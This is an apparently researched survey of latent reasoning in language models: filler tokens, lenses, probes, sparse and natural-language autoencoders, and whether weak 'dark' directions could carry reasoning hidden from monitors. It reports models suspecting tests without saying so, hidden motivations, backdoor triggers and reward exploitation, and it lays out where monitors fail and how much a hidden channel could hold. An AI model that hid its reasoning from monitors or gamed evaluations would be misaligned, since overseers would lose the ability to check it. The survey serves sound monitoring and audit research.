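Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't let it do more steps in sequence. A hundred dots give the model a hundred more positions, each with its own vector at every layer, so it can look up two facts side by side instead of fitting both into one vector. But a result that forms at the first dot in layer 40 can influence later dots only from layer 41 upwards. The dots can't carry that result back to the bottom layer, because they are the same whatever the model has computed.

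Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this argument. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of simple operations between two points that a person can read, such as two tokens. A simple operation combines at most two numbers. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n operations in sequence, because many pairs can be added at once. For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, the researchers calculated an upper bound of

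11,322 + 20 log₂ T

T appears in the bound because attention sums contributions from all positions. Adding 1,000 dots to a text of 1,000 tokens raises the bound by 20, or less than 0.2%. But the bound counts arithmetic operations, and a single step of reasoning, such as recalling a fact, may need many of them.

Other architectures allow longer chains of unwritten steps. If a model feeds its final state back into the bottom layer as a vector, without turning it into a word, the chain can continue for as long as the model runs. A looped transformer is more limited because it runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".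 Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reused layers add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. A remaining worry is that a developer could add loops later with little or no further training, whereas adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive.

### How many steps models manage

Models often fall well short of what their layers allow. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model sees all the connections and the last node of one branch, and must immediately name the first node of that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the right one back from its end.

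A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, managed three unwritten steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with worked examples in the prompt, managed seven. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing.

Rewarding only the final answer seems to rarely teach a model a long unwritten procedure, but a model that learns one in another way may be able to run it. Language models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems succeeded on problems with up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Models that wrote out their steps learned to solve 20-step problems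 in only 20 training updates.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two of those facts without writing out their reasoning, though they sometimes combined an invented fact with a natural one. Brauer and colleagues cite a study by Biran and colleagues that suggests one reason for such failures. The models in that study found the first fact in early layers and looked up the second in later ones. Copying a late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, so the models had often found the first fact too late to use it.

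GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does much better than earlier models. In an informal test that month, Subramani asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport. Different versions of the question described the city less and less directly:

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
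|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts without written reasoning. From 24 such prompts, Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five linked facts, some of them fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. Subramani tentatively suggests that loops let Astra repeatedly retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would solve the problem Biran and colleagues identified, but testing this explanation would require access to Astra's internal states.

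*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* instead measures how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, and Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though that range depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few failures for a good fit, and the short-answer tasks alone gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes.

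The time a task takes a person can't be reliably converted into a number of steps. Subramani thinks that people who know the facts could answer the questions in the table in under two minutes, yet Astra often fails the longer ones. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, Astra made no mistakes.

### When dots began to help

In 2023, a Redwood Research study, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that filler tokens did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) confirmed this for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but also showed that small transformers can learn to use filler dots for computation. These models needed training specific to the task, with examples of reasoning whose steps could run in parallel.

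By 2025, frontier models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited from filler without any such training. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%. In the tests of Astra, counting to 500 added 12 points to its score of 77% on competition mathematics, but counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on one test with numerical answers.

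### Reading the dots in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

Outside researchers cannot inspect the internal states of Claude or Gemini, so Brauer and colleagues used two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose four kinds of questions whose intermediate values they could check. The table gives accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
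|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we would expect if the models use filler as working space, because filler tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them. This result also counts against the idea that an odd-looking prompt just makes a model more careful. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, benefited even when it produced the filler itself.

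Without filler, the position that produces the answer in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler dots, this fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots, which had themselves attended to the question. Dots would be natural attention sinks because they have no content of their own, so attention alone does not show that they hold anything useful.

The logit lens showed that models do reason in unwritten steps. For sums of two facts, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second in later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. A Jacobian lens found the three values at the same layers and positions, with accuracy within two points of the logit lens's.

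The equations are a better test of sequential reasoning. In the table's example, the chain runs from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed such values one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give the ordinary single pass more positions to compute in, as the depth argument predicts. The extra positions may help even when the steps must happen in order, perhaps because several positions can hold copies of a value, which makes errors less likely.

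### Moving the cached states

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the dots hold by transplanting cached keys and values between questions. For example, one question might add 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, and another might add 93 to tungsten's atomic number, 74. They run the first question but replace all the keys and values cached at its dots with those from the second. If the model uses the dots, its answer should move from 128 towards 167.

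Over 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the second question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96th to 11th and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th and became the model's answer in 6% of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer, but they are not the only influence, since the answer position can still attend to the question directly.

In a more selective test on sums of two facts with 50 dots, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the lens could read the first number in at least 15% of examples. This raised the other answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole row. Transplanting the remaining 41 positions raised it by only 12.

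### Recovering the values without knowing the question

A monitor would not know in advance which values to look for. The researchers therefore applied the logit lens to every dot in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples to remove tokens that always appear, added up what remained, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then guessed from this list what the model had been working on, without seeing the question or the answer.

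The table shows how often the top two tokens, or Sonnet's top two guesses, included the hidden value. For sums, they had to include both numbers. The table covers only questions the model answered correctly.

| Task and model | Top two tokens | Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
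| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

Some of Sonnet's success comes from its own knowledge. The list often contains words from the question, and anyone who sees "tungsten" can supply its atomic number, 74. Brauer and colleagues tested this by replacing the two correct numbers in the lists with random ones. Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. They conclude that Sonnet mostly selects from the list, and the large drop supports this, but the high scores for sums overstate how often the numbers themselves were readable. The equations give the cleanest result because they use made-up variable names and random numbers, so Sonnet had nothing to infer from and added almost nothing.

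Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that split cleanly into nameable steps and to models that are not trying to evade the lens. They note that the method cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions orthogonal to the vocabulary. Their further claim that a different lens would not help is a little too strong, because a Jacobian lens can recover some content from such directions, although it found nothing more on their tasks.

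### Reasoning in code

A model can also write its reasoning in a form that people cannot easily read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "spider" becomes "fcvqre". The model still answered in English. Unlike dots, this text carries results from one token to the next, so it allows as many steps as ordinary written reasoning.

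In one experiment, researchers asked a model 50 questions that each took two intermediate steps. One was to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space (Sally Ride, whom the question did not name). In the later middle layers, the logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in encoded form, and it worked best around layer 58 of 80. A small language model then turned these words into readable paragraphs, and a larger one graded how well the paragraphs matched the true reasoning. Keeping only words that the lens showed with high confidence improved the grades considerably, while averaging over several layers hardly helped.

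ROT-13 is an easy case for the lens. Fang and Marks only lightly modified a model that already reasoned in English, and they did not retrain its unembedding. The simplest solution was probably to keep reasoning in English and translate in the last layers, and the lens reads the state before the translation. Fang and Marks point out that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words at all. In that case, the lens might have no English stage to read.

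### Reasoning in vectors

Some models reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a method called CODI, in which a model learns to replace written steps with a short series of vectors. Their main model was tiny, with three layers and six of these "thought" vectors. The task was a chain of sums:

s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

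For the inputs 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate value s_2 is 29, and the answer is 88 − 50 = 38. The logit lens found s_2 at all six thought vectors, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. The last input instead went directly to the position that produces the answer.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the intermediate value mattered. They changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then copied in part of the state from the original run. Copying the state at the marker that opens the series restored every answer. Copying the first vector restored about 80%, the second up to about 70%, and the later ones none, although the lens could still read s_2 from them. Some of the readable values may therefore be spare copies.

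With three steps, the lens showed both intermediate values. With four or more, it showed only the last one or two. Linear probes, which do not use the vocabulary, also failed to detect the earlier ones, so the model probably did not keep them in any simple form. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier steps the task allows a model to discard. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of that information is lost. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero preserves all of it. With a prime, the model was less accurate, and the intermediate values became faint or vanished.

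Looped models have received less attention. A 30-hour student project, *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, found that a logit lens could sometimes show Huginn-3.5B correcting its answer from loop to loop.

### What these studies could not have found

All these experiments favour the lens because the researchers picked tasks whose steps have names, then counted how often those names appeared. A recovery rate of 82% to 94% measures how many of the expected values appeared, not how much of the hidden computation the lens can read. If a model used ten internal quantities to solve an equation and only three had names, the lens could find all three and miss the other seven.

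The transplants are a partial check, because they measure the effect on the answer whether or not the lens can read what is moved. If important content about the first number were at dots where the lens found nothing readable, transplanting the 41 remaining positions should have had a large effect, and it did not. But a transplant moves everything at a position, including anything in directions that the unembedding barely reads. The result therefore shows that the lens finds content at the right positions, but not that the model uses the part the lens can read. Swapping only the readable part would test that. When Gurnee and colleagues did this in Claude, it changed the answer about twice as often as swapping the rest did.

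Lens studies can also report the lens's failures if other evidence shows that a computation took place. For example, Sonnet 4.5's line breaks showed that it had counted characters, though no number appeared in the lens. The star-shaped networks would allow a similar test with steps that researchers can count. A model that beats guessing must have traced the branch, so each node on the branch that the lens fails to show would count as a miss.

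## Which tools do not depend on the vocabulary?

The logit lens and its tuned and Jacobian versions all end with the unembedding, so they can only rank tokens. Other tools work on the residual-stream vector itself and can respond to a direction that the unembedding ignores, but none of these tools is reliable enough to use alone.

### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, researchers collect states from texts that have a certain property and texts that lack it, then fit a vector w and a number b so that

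score(h) = w · h + b

is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The vector w can point in any direction. In the three-coordinate model, a probe with w = (0, 0, 1) separates the states (1, 0.8, 3) and (1, 0.8, −3) perfectly, while the logit lens gives the same reading for both.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares a probe with the logit lens on analogy questions in Gemma 2 9B. The probability of the correct option typically rose at earlier layers with the probe than with the lens. The probe read the whole state, so its advantage may come from earlier layers using different coordinates rather than from weak directions.

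The contrast is clearer for information that has no obvious token. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) put hints into multiple-choice questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, then ran the questions again without the hints to see whether a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this causal effect from the model's state, but monitors given only the logit lens's top 30 tokens recovered little of it.

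Few tests isolate the weakest directions. The false-answer detector that Hu and colleagues trained on them did much better than one trained on random singular directions, but that comparison does not involve the lens. Kuleshova and colleagues come closer, using a measure that needs no trained probe. They wanted to detect answers and summaries that are not supported by the text a model was given, and their measure is the share of the state's length that lies in the dark subspace:

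dark share = |dark part of h| / |h|

A low share suggests that the model is making little use of the text. The comparison score, based on the logit lens, measures how much the MLPs change the lens's token probabilities. Large changes suggest that the model is drawing on its memory. The table shows how often each score ranked a random unsupported output as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would give 50%.

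| Task and model | Dark share | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, Mistral 7B | 77% | 74% |
| Long answers, Llama 2 7B | 72% | 63% |
| Long answers, Llama 2 13B | 72% | 70% |
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 71% | 69% |
| Summaries, Gemma 3 4B | 69% | 64% |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 65% |

The dark share did better in five of the six cases, though most of the differences are no larger than the variation between test runs. The choice of directions affects the score. For long answers from Llama 2 7B, the score fell from 72% to 50% with directions from the middle of the spectrum and to 52% with random ones. But the two scores measure different things, so the table does not show that the lens missed a fact that the dark subspace contained. The dark share is also a single number that measures only the amount of dark content, so it cannot show what that content means.

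A probe can mislead by finding information that the model never uses, or by learning to work out the answer itself from other information in the state. Barez and colleagues describe a check for each problem. Amnesic probing removes the information that the probe relies on and tests whether the model's behaviour changes. A control task trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those almost as well, its accuracy on the real task means little. Neither check addresses the main limitation of probes, which is that they need labelled examples, and researchers can't label a property they haven't thought of.

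### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It turns a state h into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of f is a feature whose direction is a column of W_dec. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ, so a direction's importance in training depends on how much states vary along it, not on its effect on the logits.

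Such a tool should therefore find the effective null space if states vary enough there. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for it in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They were studying dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers had suspected were training artifacts. They measured what share of each feature's input direction lay in the unembedding's last 10 singular directions. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the features. Three quarters of the remaining features were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense features in the autoencoder.

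The tokens that these features promote reveal little about them, because the model rarely saw most of those tokens in training. Sun and colleagues instead held the state constant along one feature's direction at a time and measured the entropy of the predictions. Holding some of these features constant changed the entropy far more than doing the same with random features. The strongest feature's effect shrank considerably when they froze the scale of the final normalization, as happens with entropy neurons. That feature belongs to a pair with nearly opposite directions, because an autoencoder needs two features to represent both positive and negative values along one line. The pair's combined activity closely tracked the model's entropy.

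Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues guess that some of them track attention sinks. No attention head comes after the last layer, so a sink signal there would be left over from earlier layers. Testing this would require looking for the same directions in the middle layers, where later heads could still use them.

Features outside the null space can also be hard to name. Some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others seem to stand for whichever topic is current, so a fixed label would be wrong for most texts. One pair of these features distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs and used a language model to judge the results by examples. It rated 2% to 5% of the results unclear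 when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance in the states it reproduces. Massive activations make this figure misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Autoencoders reproduce that direction almost perfectly. If w_1 is its share of the variance, then

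unexplained share of everything ≈ (1 − w_1) × unexplained share of the rest

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rest is only about 0.11% of the variance. The autoencoder missed 33% of that part, or about 0.04% of the total variance, so its reported score was 99.96%.

Massive activations also distort tests that delete features. Researchers rank a model's features by deleting them one at a time and measuring the damage. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. This happens because an autoencoder can build the same long vector from many combinations of features. For example, it can make (2, 0) from (1, 1) and (1, −1), because their second coordinates cancel. Deleting one of the two leaves the other's second coordinate in the state, which disturbs the model. In the four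 models that Delisle and Tan tested, removing only the parts of the features perpendicular to the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed most of this. In each of the affected models, at least 73% of the top 50 features then had a match. In Qwen2.5-7B, the unexplained share of the rest fell by about a third but was still more than a fifth.

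The autoencoder's error is not necessarily noise. Delisle and Tan cite Engels and colleagues, who found that much of the error can be predicted linearly from the original state. An autoencoder can easily drop a small component because its training objective uses squared lengths. A component 3% as long as the state makes up only 0.09% of its squared length, even if a later layer amplifies it and the answer depends on it. An auditor should therefore run the same tests on the error h − ĥ as on the features, starting by deleting the error and checking whether the behaviour changes.

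### Patching and its illusions

Activation patching and ablation can test the effect of any direction without labels or a vocabulary. The results about the dark subspace that go beyond correlation come from these tests.

Patching only part of a state can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for English texts, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real text, but a later layer would make a French word more likely if this coordinate were positive. Neither coordinate therefore affects the model's answer on real texts.

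An English text has the state (−1, 0) and a French text has the state (1, 0). Replacing the English text's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the French text's raises that component from −0.71 to 0.71 and changes the state to (0, 1). The later layer responds to the second coordinate, so the model switches to French. The patch has turned a difference in the first coordinate, which no later layer uses, into a value of the second coordinate that never occurs without patching, so the switch does not show that the diagonal direction stores the language.

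Patching both coordinates at once gives (1, 0), the actual French state, and has no effect. It is therefore a warning sign when an effect appears if researchers patch a small subspace but disappears if they patch more of the state. Another warning sign is a patched state with values outside the normal range. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because that search selects for such combinations.

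The dark subspace comes from the unembedding weights rather than from a search of this kind, so the illusion is less likely. But a dark swap still combines the visible part of one state with the dark part of another, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. Kuleshova and colleagues partly addressed this with their control swaps and by rescaling each swapped state to its original length.

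### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a state in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a state in place of a token and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to reproduce the state. Training makes the result as close as possible to the original:

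loss = average of |h − reconstructor(explanation)|²

The state enters the verbalizer at the bottom and passes through all its layers, so the verbalizer can learn to respond to directions that the unembedding ignores. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the explanations are nonsense. The finished NLAs reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance.

Nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks:

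- Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly, so the two copies probably do not rely on a hidden code.
- Deleting true claims about the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. False claims were common, and they did not become rarer with training.
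- At the end of a line of verse, an explanation said that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote it to refer to a mouse, and added the resulting difference between the two reconstructed states to the model's own state. This changed the rhyme about half the time.
- In 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In seven of these ten, it never wrote that it did. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the NLA flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

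NLAs also helped in a mock audit, though the auditor still failed most of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with an NLA, but without access to the model's training data, discovered the model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

Good reconstruction does not prove that an explanation is accurate. If the verbalizer swaps the words "ant" and "spider" and the reconstructor swaps them back, the loss is unchanged but readers are misled. Denamganaï proves a general version of this argument and also tests how much readers learn from the explanations. A language model had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set that included similar but false ones. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with unrelated evidence and 100% is perfect.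 The model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with NLA explanations, at most 7% with the logit lens, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself.

### Would an NLA describe a small but decisive component?

NLAs can report content that makes up only a small part of a state. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of Claude's states that their lens reads accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, and NLAs report content of that kind, such as a planned rhyme. Naming "rabbit" probably helps the reconstructor recover much more than the rhyme, because a state that contains this plan also contains related material about animals and verse. Naming a component that is unrelated to the rest of the state does not help in this way. If such a component has a tenth of the state's length, omitting it loses about 1% of the squared length, far less than these NLAs already leave unexplained.

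The hint experiment is the most direct evidence, because the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint even though it had determined the answer and a linear probe could detect this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related problem in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. The explanations got better at naming a plausible method for a maths problem during the first 100 training steps and then got worse, although the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. Another possible reason for the missing hint is that the state holds little about what the model would have done without it. Bazzani and Mossing consider this possible for their own hint test, but Denamganaï's probe makes it less likely for the models it covered.

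The layer also matters. An NLA trained just before the midpoint of one model described the model's knowledge that it was exploiting flaws in its scoring system, while NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer states from 28 layers at once, which helped it find content from early layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may hold information, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, in a form that it cannot put into words.

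NLAs also need much more compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each state, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Using a probe, using a sparse autoencoder, or measuring the dark share takes only a few matrix multiplications.

### An order of inspection

An auditor with full access to a model's weights can combine these tools, starting with the steps that assume the least about the content.

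1. Measure the share of each state in weak directions. Fold the learned gain of the final normalization into the unembedding, compute the singular directions, and treat those with singular values near zero separately from the rest of the weakest 5%. Record the share for every layer and position, and keep the first token and other sinks apart. Ordinary text can already produce a high share, so the useful comparison is between the task under suspicion and similar harmless tasks. A low share does not rule anything out, since a later layer can amplify a small component.
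2. Remove that share, or swap it with the share from another prompt. Swapping is usually better because it leaves a realistic amount of dark content in place. Leave the first token unchanged, and compare the effect with that of equally damaging swaps elsewhere in the spectrum. Measure the behaviour in question as well as the average loss, which can hide a large effect on a few tokens. At the last layer, repeat the test with the normalization frozen to separate changes in confidence from changes in the relative scores of tokens.
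3. Locate the components that read the content. The input matrices show which heads and MLPs are able to read weak directions. To find those that actually do, give the swapped state to one component at a time while all the others receive the original. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, offer a finer method, which splits each head and MLP into the singular directions of its own matrices. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction, keeping as few as possible while preserving the model's predictions on a task. The auditor can then check which of the remaining directions overlap with the weak directions of the unembedding.
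4. Interpret the content. If the query or key matrices read it, it probably steers attention, and the auditor should look at which positions gain or lose attention after a swap. If value matrices or MLPs read it, probes and sparse autoencoders are more suitable, and an NLA can suggest properties to look for. Whatever the interpretation, the auditor should test it by changing only the part of the state that it describes.

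Kuleshova and colleagues carried out versions of the first two steps. They leave the third to future work.

All four steps require reading or changing internal states, so none is possible through an interface that returns only text. Kuleshova and colleagues note this limit for their own detector. An outside tester can still change the prompt and compare the answers, which is how Denamganaï established that a hint had mattered. The tester can also check whether a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. These tests can show that a model used a hint or took unwritten steps, but not which directions it stored them in.

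## Could these directions hold concealed reasoning?

These directions have enough room to hold concealed reasoning, and nothing in the transformer architecture prevents it, but researchers have not yet found a model doing this. They have found content that affects the output but does not appear in any lens. They have also found chains of reasoning that models did not write out, but the researchers could mostly read them.

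Hiding reasoning from people who read a model's text is different from hiding it from people who inspect its internal states. In November 2026, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues reported in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that they had trained models whose latent computation decided an outcome without appearing in the visible reasoning. They point out that a monitor could still detect this computation in the internal states.

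### Five conditions for a hidden channel

A signal inside a model can carry a hidden step of reasoning only if all of these hold:

1. Its content varies with the input. A constant vector cannot hold an intermediate result.
2. An attention head or MLP writes it.
3. It survives until the layer that needs it.
4. A later component reads it.
5. The result reaches the output, and no other component cancels it on the way.

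The table applies these conditions to six kinds of signal. "Shown" means an experiment has established the point in at least one model, and "ruled out" means the model's design prevents it.

| Signal | Varies with the input | A component writes it | Survives across layers | A later component reads it | Reaches the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink, with a fixed start marker | Ruled out | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
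| Content of later sinks and their tags | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Image content in vision registers | Shown | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Entropy neurons | Shown | Shown | Ruled out | Ruled out | Shown |
| Off-output content in middle layers | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Values at filler positions | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |

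The first-token sink meets all but one of the conditions. Later heads depend on it and deleting it ruins the model's predictions, but it can't hold concealed reasoning because it is the same for every prompt.

Later sinks can differ between texts, and probes can detect from the tags whether a statement was true, but nobody has shown that later layers use this information. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) tested for such use in language models that receive a graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another, as extra tokens. In one of these models, LLaGA, the two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, which only fill empty places. They drew more attention when the graph supplied less real content. Swapping sink and non-sink positions changed performance only mildly, so these sinks are probably not the main carriers of information about the graph.

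Vision registers hold plenty of information about the image, but replacing it with a constant barely affects classification. Fesser and colleagues found a likely reason in a giant DINOv2 model with registers, where most of the registers that served as sinks had very small values, so the heads attending to them copied almost nothing. A smaller group had values of ordinary size, and any real channel for concealed reasoning would have to use those registers.

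Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can use what they write. Their null-space content affects the output only by changing the model's confidence.

Concealed reasoning would have to be an unreadable chain of computed results. The last two rows meet every condition, but for different kinds of content. In the middle layers, dark content helps models copy text and follow a passage, and a character count that no lens shows determines where a line breaks. No experiment has shown a model using one such result to compute the next, as a chain requires. At filler positions, models compute chains of values, but the logit lens can read many of those values.

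### How much would fit

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 5,120 directions, so the darkest 5% is 256 directions. If each held one bit, with a positive component for 1 and a negative one for 0, together they could store 256 bits at every token position. Naming one token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 256 bits would be enough for 17 tokens. The values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 from the equation that DeepSeek V3 solved over a row of dots need 8 bits each, or 40 in total.

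This figure is rough. It assumes that a later component can distinguish each sign from anything else the model stores in these directions. Each attention head in this model works with 128 dimensions, so no single head could read all 256 directions separately. But a direction could hold more than one bit if the model distinguished several levels along it.

A completely invisible channel would be much smaller, because most weak directions are not null. The smallest GPT-2 has only about a dozen effective null directions, which at one bit each would hold too few bits to identify one token.

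The room in these directions is also no evidence that the model uses it. There are 256 of them because the cutoff is set by rank, and a Llama 2 with random weights would have exactly as many. Spare room isn't unique to the dark subspace either, since Cancedda could remove a quarter of all directions from the middle of the network with moderate harm to performance.

### The answer has to surface

The model's choice of word depends on the logits, so a hidden result can change that choice only if it ends up in directions that the unembedding reads at least weakly. This can happen very late in the network. In the small models that Oskin trained, the last few MLPs wrote almost all of the final answer's logit, with about a third coming from the last MLP, and attention contributed essentially nothing.

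A lens could therefore show the result but not the steps. If DeepSeek V3 had kept 51, 102, 81 and 243 in directions that the lens reads poorly, an observer would have seen nothing until 164 appeared near the top of the network. The output can also reveal little about the reasoning. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" may have used ten quantities, but its answer conveys at most one bit about them.

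The number of layers also limits how long a hidden chain can run before it has to pass through written tokens.

### Why the possibility is hard to dismiss

A hidden channel needs no special part, only weights that write a direction in one layer and read it in another.

Tests on ordinary text would easily miss a hidden channel that the model rarely uses. If a model used such a channel on one token in 100,000, Cancedda's main sample of 13,268 tokens would have an 88% chance of containing no instance.

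Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the Jacobian lens is sufficient for monitoring. They warn that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour until it became automatic, the lens might miss it, as it misses character counting for line breaks.

The lens may be especially poor at reading numbers. In one experiment, researchers swapped concepts such as France and China in 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Claude's top answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, and number words did worst. Either Claude computes with small numbers outside the part of its state that the lens reads, or it represents them along directions that do not match the tokens for those numbers. Both explanations matter for concealment, because the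 intermediate results of a calculation are usually numbers.

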